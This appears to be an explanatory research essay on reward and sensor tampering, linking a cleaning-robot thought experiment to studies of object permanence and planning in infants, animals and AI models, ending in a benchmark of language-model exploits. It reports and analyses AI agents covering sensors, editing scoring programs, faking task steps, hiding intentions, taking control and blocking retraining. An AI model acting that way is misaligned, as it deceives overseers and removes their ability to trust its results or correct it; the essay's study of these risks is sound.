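A robot that maximizes the reward it expects to receive chooses by the last column, so it rewrites the program. If it cannot reach the program, it covers the lens.

Everitt and colleagues describe a design, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. A robot built this way gives the rewriting plan a score of only 2, because the 100 would come from a different program and doesn't count. But its present program takes its input from the camera, so covering the lens scores 10, and the robot chooses that. This design removes the motive to tamper with the reward function but not the motive to tamper with the sensor.

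A robot with Hibbard's kind of utility compares the actual levels of cleanliness, as far as its model can predict them. It cleans the room because cleaning would bring the level to 7, while the photograph would leave it at 2. Everitt and colleagues get the same choice by having the robot use its current reward function and apply it to its beliefs about the room instead of the camera image.

Whether more understanding changes what the robot does depends on what it is trying to maximize. Suppose it cannot reach the reward program, and the photograph fools the camera with probability p. The expected reading from covering the lens is then 10p + 2(1 − p), which is higher than the 7 from cleaning when p is greater than 5/8. A robot that maximizes the reading would clean while it gave the photograph a 50 percent chance of working, but would cover the lens if it learned enough to raise its estimate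 to 90 percent. For the robot that cares about the room, covering the lens is worth 2 at any value of p.

However, this solution needs a good model. Hibbard points out that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. If the cleaning robot's model only predicts the next camera image, it doesn't represent the room behind the photograph, so the robot has no estimate of the room's actual cleanliness to use in comparisons.

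Everitt and colleagues explain when an agent would have reason to form a better model. In one version of their diamond-collecting grid, the agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view that stay there as it moves. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear and it sees clearly again. An agent trained to predict what it will see later has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds, since they may come back into view. If corrupted observations never cleared, that reason would be much weaker.

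The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, or an agent with accurate beliefs about the room could still pursue the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reversed the order to (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage the opposite behavior, even though nothing in the world had changed.

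### The argument that tampering is the best policy

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that tampering is the rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward. They compare such an agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but an adult grizzly that understands its own strength can just take the fish.

For an AI system, the equivalent of the fish is a number in computer memory. Each time the system did a task well during training, the computer also stored a high number. A simple agent may only associate reward with doing the tasks. Bengio and colleagues expect an agent that understands how reinforcement learning works to see the rise in that number as a deeper explanation of its successes. If the agent can write the number itself, it can get the maximum at every step, even when it cannot do what people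 ask.

They do not require the agent to have tampered before. But they acknowledge that an agent would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to predict that such an untested act would succeed. Putting a photograph in front of a lens takes far less understanding.

The best policy would also have to prevent people from interrupting the reward. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the agent would have an incentive to protect itself, hide its intentions and wait until it had a workable plan to take control. Ring and Orseau reach a related result when they allow the environment to change an agent's code. In a simple case, the best reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because the box guarantees full reward as long as the agent remains intact.

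Byrnes disagrees with Bengio and colleagues about whether the agent wants reward itself. If it does, tampering follows as directly as choosing 100 over 7 in the room example. Byrnes argues that training usually produces an agent that wants things that came just before reward, such as a pressed button. Bengio and colleagues think a sufficiently intelligent agent will reinterpret its past rewards and come to pursue the number in memory. Byrnes would accept that the agent can learn this explanation of its past rewards, but not that learning it changes what the agent wants.

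As long as the robot only idles or cleans, the three columns of its training record match, with 2 in each when it idles and 7 in each when it cleans. All three objectives fit that record equally well, so the record alone can't determine which one the robot acquires. That also depends on how its learning method assigns credit. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do seek reward.

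The bear example does not help much in choosing between the two views, because the bear wants fish both before and after it realizes how strong it is. Realizing its strength gives it a new way to get fish, which is like seizing the button, and Byrnes expects that too. To be like the agent that writes to its own memory, the bear would have to lose interest in fish and go after the signal that fish produce in its brain.

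### Why ability does not supply the motive

To tamper deliberately, an agent needs the ability to foresee that an act will change the reading or the reward, and a goal that the change would serve. An agent can have one without the other. The reading-maximizing robot that gives the photograph only a 50 percent chance of working has such a goal but isn't confident enough in the method. The robot that cares about the room may know exactly how to fool the camera but have no reason to do it.

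An agent that values the world over its readings isn't tempted by false readings, but it could still tamper with its sensors for reasons other than reward. A robot that cares about the room, for example, might block its camera to stop someone from using the images to retrain it, just as Byrnes predicted in an earlier essay that an agent might sabotage the process that edits its desires.

The abilities that make deliberate tampering possible also let an agent care about things beyond its readings. An agent that cannot tell the button from a video of it can neither plan to substitute the video nor prefer the real button. To prefer a clean room to a picture of one, the cleaning robot has to understand that a photograph can fool its camera while the room behind the photograph stays dirty. A robot that understands this could cover its own lens, but it could also notice that someone else had covered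 it, take the photograph down and go on cleaning.

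## Hidden objects: knowing that things exist when they are not sensed

To represent a reading as false, an agent has to represent the thing being measured separately from the reading. Suppose a cleaning robot covers its lens with a photograph of a spotless room. It can represent what the camera now shows as false only if it has object permanence and treats the dirt as still on the floor.

A robot without object permanence might still tamper on purpose. Even if its model predicted only camera images, it could correctly predict that covering the lens with the photograph will bring the reading to 10. If the robot covers the lens for that reason, the tampering is deliberate, even though the robot has no idea that the reading is wrong. But it could not plan anything that depends on the dirt still being there, such as locking the door before a visitor walks in. Object permanence therefore looks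 necessary for concealing the tampering, and for refusing to tamper because the room itself matters, but perhaps not for tampering deliberately.

### What babies search for and what they look at

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied object permanence in the 1920s and 1930s by hiding things from his three children. A baby of about six months would reach for a toy, but when Piaget put a cloth over it, the baby stopped reaching and seemed to lose interest. If part of the toy stuck out, the baby pulled it free, so clumsiness alone did not explain why the baby stopped reaching for a covered toy. From about eight months, babies lifted the cloth.

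Babies who have just learned to find hidden objects often make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy under cloth A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the baby watches, and many babies between about 8 and 12 months still search under A. Piaget concluded that they did not yet think of the toy as separate from the action they had used to get it back.

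Piaget's hardest task was invisible displacement. The adult closes a hand around the toy, moves the hand under a cloth, leaves the toy there and shows the baby the empty hand. To search under the cloth, the baby has to infer a movement it never saw. Piaget found that children managed this at around 18 months or later.

Later experiments cast doubt on Piaget's reading of the A-not-B error. Adele Diamond found that the error depends on how long the baby has to wait before reaching. A delay of about two seconds caused it at seven and a half months, but at twelve months the delay had to be around ten seconds. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues produced the error without hiding anything. Babies who had repeatedly reached for one lid kept reaching for it after the experimenter drew their attention to another. Poor memory or a habit of reaching for one place could therefore make a baby commit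 the error even if it knows that hidden things still exist.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported an experiment that required no reaching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they grew bored. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where the box would block it. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there. The babies looked longer at the impossible event. In 1987 Baillargeon reported the same result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among babies who had grown bored quickly.

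A preference for novelty would not explain why the babies looked longer at the full swing, because they had just watched it many times and the shorter swing was the new one. Critics proposed instead that the babies looked longer because the full swing contains more movement, or because babies who are not yet fully bored sometimes prefer what is familiar. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer skipped the repeated viewing and found that babies of five and a half months looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box made it impossible.

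Baillargeon's answer rests partly on her control groups, which saw the same two movements with no box in the screen's path and did not prefer the full swing. Other experiments also make a mere preference for movement less likely. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds either a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or one that seemed to float. The babies tended to bang the first toy and drop the second, as if to test the property that had surprised them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept Baillargeon's conclusion in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* and give 3.5 months as the age at which infants represent hidden objects.

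Even on that reading, babies expect a hidden box to block a screen several months before they lift a cloth to find a toy. An expectation that affects only where a baby looks is of little use for planning. An agent that tampers with its sensors and hides the tampering would need knowledge it can act on, so searching is the more relevant measure.

### Dogs, chicks and misleading containers

Research on how animals understand objects mostly takes its ideas and methods from work with infants (Cacchione and Rakoczy, 2017). Researchers use both visible displacement tasks, in which the animal watches the object go into its hiding place, and invisible ones.

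Dogs show how a test of object permanence can mislead. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that early studies concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they did badly on invisible displacement. In these tests, an experimenter put a reward into a container, moved the container to a place the dog could not see, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Later researchers added a container to a visible displacement task as a control, and the dogs did worse there too, because they were following the container instead of the reward. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

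In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues found that dogs reliably chose the correct box only when the experimenter had left the container next to it. If the researchers had not varied where the container ended up, they could have mistaken a preference for the box beside it for an ability to infer where the hidden object had moved.

Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested newly hatched chicks that had each lived alone with an object, which they followed as they would a mother. Each chick watched its object move toward two screens, but a partition then blocked the chick's view, so it never saw which screen the object went behind. One screen was too small to hide the object, and the chicks tended to search behind the other. They could not have chosen correctly just by walking to where they had last seen the object.

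### A virtual arena with fraudsters in it

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena where a player (a person or a program) collects green and yellow rewards and avoids red patches of "lava". *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* introduced O-PIAAGETS, a set of tests for Animal-AI with more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence. In the cup tasks, a reward drops behind one of three walls, and the player has to climb the right ramp to reach it. In the grid tasks, the reward drops into one of up to twelve holes. In the chick tasks, which copy Chiandetti and Vallortigara, a reward starts rolling, the lights go out, and the reward is out of sight when they come back on.

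Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave these tasks to 30 children aged four to seven and to several kinds of program. One followed fixed rules: approach any visible reward, avoid lava and go around walls. It had no memory, so it could not have object permanence. Others used Dreamer-v3, a method in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict what will happen. Each hidden-object task had a control version with the same layout but with transparent walls or shallow holes, so that the reward stayed in view. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

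| Player | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Fixed rules, no memory | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and visible tasks | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Random movement | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The control tasks make the other numbers meaningful. In the grid, this Dreamer agent found its way to a visible reward about as well as a child, so it probably failed with hidden rewards because they were hidden. The cup tasks are much less informative. The agent passed none of the hidden versions, but it also passed only 1 percent of the visible ones, so it may have been unable to cope with the ramps.

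Comparison with the fixed-rule program helps avoid the opposite mistake of crediting an agent with object permanence it lacks. The program solved almost half of the hidden chick tasks without any memory, so a score of 49 percent on them is not evidence of object permanence. A random player solved only 3 percent, which would have been far too low a baseline.

An agent can also imitate object permanence by following a rule that works in nearly every situation. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) split into two teams to test whether analysts would notice such imitation. One team invented 30 agents and generated test results for them, and the other had to infer from the results alone what each agent could do. Two of the agents were "fraudsters", which went to wherever they had last seen the reward and did not represent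 hidden objects.

The analysts used a statistical model that estimates several abilities at once. For each demand of a task, it calculates the chance that the agent copes from the gap between its ability and the demand:

chance of coping = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

If an agent's memory lasts 3 seconds and the reward stays hidden for 1 second, the agent has an 88 percent chance of keeping track of it. If the reward stays hidden for 4 seconds, the chance is 27 percent. The model multiplies the chances for each ability, because being good at climbing ramps doesn't make up for poor vision. If an agent has a 90 percent chance each of seeing the reward and getting to it, but a 10 percent chance of keeping track of it while it is hidden, it should pass 81 percent of the visible tasks and about 8 percent of the hidden ones, whereas poor navigation would have lowered both scores.

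With this method, the analysts correctly described about three-quarters of the agents, but they credited both fraudsters with object permanence. The fraudsters passed 99 and 94 percent of the tasks. Their rule failed only on some of the chick tasks, and only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that required object permanence. An average over all the tasks can therefore hide failures on the few that distinguish an ability from an imitation of it. Burden and colleagues conclude that the analysis would have to give those few tasks more weight.

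Adding more of the same chick tasks would not be enough because, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, an agent could pass many of them by always going behind the largest wall. That rule doesn't help in the cup tasks, where all three walls are the same width, or in the grid, where there are no walls. The tasks work best as a set because an agent cannot pass all of them with a single simple rule.

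### Whether tests for animals and babies suit machines

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, learned to distrust good test scores through cases such as Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to cues its owner gave unconsciously. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz see the same problem in image-recognition networks that outperform people at naming objects but fail after changes too small for a person to notice, because they rely on surface features such as texture. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, a position paper by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), also recommends testing language models with the methods of animal research, and tries them out on transitive inference (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

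Poor scores can mislead too, because the way a test is presented can hide an ability, as it did when the container distracted the dogs. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give the example of language models that get sums with large numbers wrong. A model reads text in chunks, and the usual chunks split long numbers in awkward places. Splitting the digits into chunks from right to left greatly improves its answers.

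These are arguments for borrowing controls from animal research, not for assuming that machines develop as children do. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, go further, arguing that advanced skills in language models are fragile because the models lack the simple knowledge of objects, space and other minds that children build on. They acknowledge that this explanation depends on machine and human minds being built alike in some way. If quite different mechanisms can produce the same high-level reasoning, a machine may not need the foundations that a child needs.

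Tests on many models give some support to that possibility. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that accept both text and images on 1,503 questions about twelve abilities, from object permanence to tool use. On object permanence, people scored 88 percent, GPT-4o 53 percent, and the reasoning model o1 57 percent. InternVL3-78B scored 74 percent, the best result among the 30 models they list in detail. On tool use, GPT-4o scored 97 percent, above the human average of 92. Across models, scores on object permanence correlated only weakly with scores on most of the abilities that children acquire later.

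Li and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack a proper foundation. It could also mean that the models did not need object permanence to answer questions about tools, perhaps because their training text describes so many of them. Either way, a model's success on a task that children master late does not prove that it has the abilities they develop earlier.

It is also unclear how well the permanence questions test permanence. In a typical one, a video shows someone hiding a ball under a cup and shuffling the cups, and the model must identify where the ball is. A model that loses track of the cups will answer incorrectly even if it represents the ball as still being under one of them. To check for shortcuts, Li and colleagues also made altered copies of 45 questions from across the test, with the same wording but the opposite correct answer. A model that understands what is being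 tested should get both versions right. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered copies.

### Newer models and newer tests

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models than that study did, using 388 basic vision questions that rely as little as possible on language, such as finding a matching shape or following a tangled line. Adults got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent, and in a smaller trial it was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. It got only 13 percent on following lines from one end to the other. None of this tests object permanence directly, since the lines stay in view. But it makes the results with shuffled cups harder to interpret, because a model that loses track of a visible line where it crosses another may well lose track of a cup when it passes behind another.

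Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, looked at the order in which abilities appear. They trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, roughly what a child sees in three months. To compare abilities, they measured how much of the training had passed when each reached 80 percent of its eventual improvement:

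| Ability | Share of training completed |
|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 4.6% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | 8.7% |
| Tracking how points move between frames | 17.4% |
| Separating objects from their surroundings | 69.8% |

Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test was. Object permanence is not in the table because the model processes only two frames at a time, less than half a second apart, and has no memory beyond them. It was still almost always right on most kinds of question about pushing, lifting and supporting objects. A model can evidently learn a good deal about how visible objects behave without being able to track hidden ones.

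Other researchers have tried to train object permanence directly. Zhang and colleagues built 150 kinds of animated scene in which, for example, balls roll into a tunnel or two boxes close over different objects and swap places. They used 1.5 million clips to train a video model called PWM-WROP to continue such scenes. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made which. In one failure, three balls rolled into a tunnel and Gemini Omni Flash's video ended with four. In another, a turntable carried a cup with a ball under it to the far side, and Seedance 2.5's video showed the cup now at the front being lifted.

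PWM-WROP came third overall, behind two commercial models tied for first. Among the four models that continue a video from its last frame, it came first, with a rating 222 points above the runner-up's, which means it should win about 78 percent of their comparisons. But the judges considered natural motion and fit with the text prompt as well as whether objects persisted. The test scenes also came from the same 150 generators as the model's training clips, so it could have learned how each kind of scene ends. A fairer test would use a kind of hiding that the model had never encountered.

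Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the internal predictions of a model, V-JEPA 2, instead of its videos. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into an internal description, and its predictor fills in the description of the hidden parts. They made pairs of videos in which a rolling ball continues in one and vanishes in the other, and hid the strip where this happens. They checked whether the predictor's description of the strip was closer to the version with the ball or the version without it.

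When the ball went out of sight, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92 percent of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this fell to zero. The predictor did somewhat better when the ball was standing still, and one of the three model sizes kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds when most of the surrounding picture was masked, as it was in training. A faint trace of the ball also remained in the predictions, but it was too weak to make them closer to the version with the ball.

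After a box closed over the ball, the encoder's description still contained information about what was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the test, but the predictor made almost no use of it. This resembles the gap between looking and searching in babies.

The same model had scored 84.2 percent on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark built around objects passing behind screens. After Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on scenes with containers, it kept a ball in a box in every test scene, up from 5 percent, and the benchmark score rose to 93.3 percent. Training on scenes without containers also raised the benchmark score but didn't teach the model to keep the ball, so the benchmark evidently measures something other than this ability.

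Another training method used ordinary video with parts hidden some of the time. After this training, the predictor no longer lost the moving ball so quickly, but it mostly left the ball where it had disappeared. At 0.8 seconds, 77 percent of its predictions were closest to a version in which the ball had stopped there, and only 18 percent were closest to the one in which it had rolled on.

Specialized systems do better. *iSEE* (2026) describes a tracker that learns from video without labels and can follow an object after a cone covers it and carries it away. With a fixed camera, it scored 80.9 out of 100 for locating hidden objects, compared with 85.0 for a system trained with labels. Machines can therefore learn to keep track of a carried object, but a general-purpose video model doesn't necessarily learn this from watching a lot of video.

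### Files and processes out of sight

An agent that works on software constantly deals with hidden things, because it sees only the text that its commands print. A log file still exists after the agent clears the screen, and a background program may keep running without printing anything. If the agent deletes the log line that reports an error, the faulty code remains. To represent the log as false, the agent has to distinguish the fault from the report of it, just as the cleaning robot has to distinguish the dirt from the picture.

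Tests with toys and screens probably measure this ability poorly. A model can fail the cup questions because it can't follow cups in a video, but keeping track of a file requires no vision. Rogero describes language models that edited the code that computed their own scores. These models worked through long sequences of commands on files that were mostly not displayed. Low scores on shuffled cups therefore don't show that such models cannot keep track of what they have hidden.

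Success with files is not conclusive either. A language model's input usually includes the earlier part of its session, so the model can repeat the contents of a file it printed an hour ago without representing the file as something that exists elsewhere. This resembles the fraudsters' rule of going to where they last saw the reward, and it works until something changes the file.

The controls from animal research suggest how to test for the difference. For an invisible displacement task, a tester could have the agent read a file and then start a script that moves or rewrites the file without printing anything. An agent that keeps track of the file should no longer trust what it read. A control version would print the change, to check that the agent can handle the commands. Some agents might reread every file out of habit, so another version should penalize rereading and include a script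 that leaves the file alone.

The tester could bring the test closer to tampering by having the agent switch off a failing check and then asking it what an untouched copy of that check would show. If the agent answers that the copy would still fail, it has represented the fault as persisting after the report of it is gone. The tester would have to use faults unlike those in the model's training text, where many programmers explain that silencing a test doesn't fix the code.

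## Cloths, strings and tubes: acting on one thing to get another

A baby who knows there is a toy under a cloth still has to understand that moving the cloth is a way to get it. According to Shinskey and Munakata (2003), infants search more for an object when darkness hides it than when a cover does. One possible reason is that they know the object is there but can't yet remove one thing to reach another. Another is that their memory of the object is too weak to last when they see a cover in its place.

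Holding a lighter to a thermostat to cool a room involves the same kind of means-end reasoning, which psychologists have mostly studied with toys and food.

### Pulling a cloth to get a toy

The psychologist Peter Willatts placed toys out of babies' reach on supports, such as a cloth, that the babies could pull toward themselves. Piaget had seen babies pull a support like this late in their first year, but they also pulled it when the toy was not on it. He concluded that they did not understand that the toy had to rest on the support.

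Willatts (1984), in *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports*, found more understanding than that. Nine-month-olds removed a barrier and pulled the support when the toy was on it, but ignored the support when the toy was not on it. This comparison matters because babies enjoy handling cloths. If they pulled an empty cloth just as often, getting the toy could be a side effect of play. When nine-month-olds could choose between supports holding a familiar toy and a new one, they chose the new toy, whereas six-month-olds chose at random.

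Willatts also looked at how babies pulled. In *Shifting goals*, Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015) based their criteria partly on his work, counting a pull as planful if the baby kept looking at the toy, drew in the cloth in one continuous movement, and touched the toy within three seconds of finishing the pull. The 48 eight-month-olds they tested met these criteria in an average of 6.4 of 13 trials, and did so more often as the session went on.

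A baby may show some of these signs without having a plan. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* quotes Piaget's description of his six-month-old son, Laurent, trying to get a sheet of paper from the hood of his bassinet. Laurent first shook himself and waved his arms, as he always did when something was out of reach. Then he pulled a string that hung from the hood, harder and harder, while staring at the paper. When the paper was about to fall, he let go of the string and grabbed it. He was looking at his goal, but pulling the string may have been just another thing he did when he wanted something.

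*The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan, 2014) raises a similar doubt about Willatts's results with eight-month-olds. A baby might pull any cloth automatically, notice the toy moving, and only then reach for it. Older babies could seem more intentional because they notice more at the edge of their vision and make larger arm movements.

Fagard and colleagues followed five infants from about 12 months, giving them a cardboard rake and a toy that was out of reach. When the toy lay inside the head of the rake, almost any pull brought it closer, and infants often got it at 12 months. But if the toy came only part of the way, they often stopped using the rake and reached for the toy by hand. When the toy was clearly separate from the rake, they first succeeded between 16 and 20 months, after 23 to 35 trials spread over several months.

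Choosing between several strings is also hard for infants. *Comparison of active and purely visual performance in a multiple-string means-end task* (Rat-Fischer, O'Regan and Fagard) notes that infants can pull a single string to get a toy by 12 months, but most still fail at 16 months when only one of several strings leads to the toy. They might know which string is right but be unable to stop themselves from grabbing another. To test this, the researchers tracked infants' eyes while an adult faced the same choice. Only infants who had succeeded at the task themselves looked at the right string before the adult pulled it, so poor self-control does not fully explain the failures.

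Even so, infants seem to do some planning by their first birthday. *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight* reports that infants adjusted how hard they pulled a cloth according to how heavy they expected the block on it to be. They had to choose the force before the block moved, so its movement could not have guided them.

### Birds that pull up their food

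In the string-pulling task, meat hangs from a perch on a long string. The bird has to pull up some of the string with its bill, step on it to stop it from slipping back, and repeat this until it can reach the meat. The biologist Bernd Heinrich found that ravens could do this without lengthy trial and error. He proposed that they had insight, meaning that they imagined possible actions and chose between them by their likely results.

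*An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence from ravens. The birds did not try to pull up food that was too large. When two strings hung at a slant, they pulled the one with food on it, even though the other string was directly above the food. But when the strings crossed, only one raven consistently chose correctly.

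In a later experiment by Heinrich and Thomas Bugnyar, ravens had to pull a string down to raise the meat. Only those with experience of ordinary string pulling succeeded. Heinrich and Bugnyar suggested that the inexperienced birds did not understand the counterintuitive link between pulling down and the meat going up. Taylor and colleagues point out that a raven pulling the string down could not watch the meat at the same time.

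They think the ordinary task may be easy because the bird can watch the meat. Each pull brings the meat closer, and each step on the string keeps it there. If seeing this is rewarding, a bird can build up the sequence one move at a time, without having to find a long sequence by chance.

A test of this idea used 12 wild New Caledonian crows, a species known for using tools. Four started with the ordinary task, and three of them got the meat on their first trial. These four then had to pull the string through a three-centimeter-wide hole in a sheet of plywood. They could see the meat only by looking straight down the hole, which made it hard to judge whether it was getting closer. They stepped on the string after 55.7 percent of pulls, down from 96.5 percent, and made ten times as many errors.

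Four other crows that had never pulled strings were tested with the plywood. Only one got the meat, on its fifth trial, and it improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it. The last group of four had a mirror that showed the meat from the side, and two of them solved the task about as efficiently as the experienced birds.

The groups were very small. All four experienced crows did worse with the plywood, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse, there was a 1 in 16 chance of this happening. Even a bird with a plan might fumble when it can't see well. The crows' most common mistake, stopping after one correct pull and step, is harder to reconcile with a plan. A bird that had worked out in advance why pulling and stepping brings up the meat should have continued.

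In a follow-up experiment in 2012, crows had to choose between two strings, only one of which led to food, and none reliably chose the right one. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) explains that the birds solve the problem as they make the food move, not in their heads beforehand. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)* (2021), Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara found that seven of 12 cockatoos got the food on their first attempt. This may not show planning either, because a first attempt consists of many small pulls, and the bird can see the result of each one.

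Feedback may not explain everything either. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* reports that kea, parrots among the best string-pullers, could not choose the correct string from two loose ones, even after practice in which they saw the reward move when they pulled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* also cautions against accepting explanations based on simple learning by default, since these need evidence too.

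### Crows that do plan

New Caledonian crows can plan in other tasks. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) arranged a problem around a wooden screen so that a crow could see only one stage at a time. In one version, the crow started with a short stick, which it had to use to get a stone out of a tube in another compartment. It then had to drop the stone onto a platform in a third compartment to release meat. Another compartment held a tempting but useless second stick.

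The crow therefore had to remember where the stone was and what it could be used for before deciding where to take the stick. In the 2018 tests, the researchers counted a trial as a failure if the crow carried a tool to one device, looked at the device and moved on without using the tool. One crow, Saturn, chose correctly in all 20 trials. A bird choosing randomly between the stone and the useless stick would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right.

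When the researchers later changed the task so that the crows had to remember which device held a tool, instead of which tool it held, three crows scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20. They struggled with a version that started with a stone instead of a stick.

The results show that some crows can choose a first move for the sake of a later one they cannot see. They do not show that an untrained crow can invent such a plan, because these crows had needed a lot of training. On average, they made about 31 errors just in learning to fetch the right tool from one of several compartments.

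### A tube with a trap

In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli described a test of whether an animal understands why its method works. They put food in a transparent horizontal tube with a small trap in the bottom, halfway along. A capuchin monkey could push the food out with a stick, but if it inserted the stick at the wrong end, the food fell into the trap. Only one of the four monkeys learned to avoid the trap reliably.

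The researchers then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything. The successful monkey kept inserting the stick at the end farther from the food, as if the trap still worked. She had apparently learned a rule about distance that let her solve the original task without understanding the trap.

However, the monkey lost nothing by sticking to her old method, since the food came out either way. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues found that adult humans also kept avoiding a trap that no longer worked, although they presumably understood how traps work. Continuing a harmless habit is therefore weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand the trap.

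In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave ten great apes a version of the trap-tube task in which they could rake the food toward themselves. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap only when it could catch the food, which is good evidence that they took its effect into account. But all three failed the original task, where they had to push the food away, so what an ape seems to understand can depend on the movement the test requires.

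The inverted tube is similar to disconnecting a thermostat to see whether a robot stops warming it with a lamp. If moving the lamp has no downside, the robot might keep doing it even if it understands the thermostat perfectly. A better test would give the useless movement a downside, such as using up battery power that the robot needs for something else.

### A sensor that gives feedback

A robot heating a thermostat with a lamp can use the rising number on the display as a guide, much as a crow pulling up meat on a string can use the sight of the meat. If the display stayed dark until evening and the robot had to put the lamp in the right place that morning, it would have no such feedback. Success on the first try without feedback along the way is the strongest behavioral sign of a plan. String pulling does not meet this standard as long as the bird can watch the food.

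### Linked tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often language models take illegitimate shortcuts in tasks with several linked steps. The models could run commands and read and write files. In one task, a model first finds the period when a computer service behaved oddly, then extracts the IDs of requests from that period, then matches them to other records. The grader recalculates the earlier results to check that the later ones follow from them.

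Thaman checked runs for six kinds of exploit. Tampering, such as editing the scoring program, made up 19 percent of exploits. Skipping or faking required steps (31 percent) and taking answers from files that were not part of the task (24 percent) were more common.

These are the exploit rates, in percent, for single tasks in standard and harder versions:

| Model | Standard | Harder |
|---|---|---|
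| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves are weak evidence about newer ones. The harder versions had more data and tighter limits but offered the same shortcuts. Honest solutions to them took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and every model exploited the shortcuts more often.

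Thaman also varied the number of linked steps from one to seven. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became moderately more common up to four, rose sharply at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly. The increase was steeper for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In chains of five steps, the average exploit rate was 8.1 percent.

The share of chains with at least one exploit would rise with length even if longer chains did not change the models' behavior, because each extra step is another opportunity. If a model had a 1 percent chance of exploiting at every step, it would do so at least once in 3.9 percent of four-step chains, 4.9 percent of five-step chains and 6.8 percent of seven-step chains. This is a steady rise, not a jump at five steps followed by a plateau.

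Thaman attributes the jump to the kind of work in step five. In all four task families, this is the first step the model cannot check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or measurements. However, chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar overall trend, with a rate of 2.3 percent at five steps, although they had no such fifth step. Moving the uncheckable step from fifth to second would help separate the effect of length from that of missing feedback.

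The data are also too thin to locate a jump with much confidence. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all 13 models, so a rate of 8.1 percent is about five chains with an exploit, divided among four families of tasks.

### What the length of a chain measures

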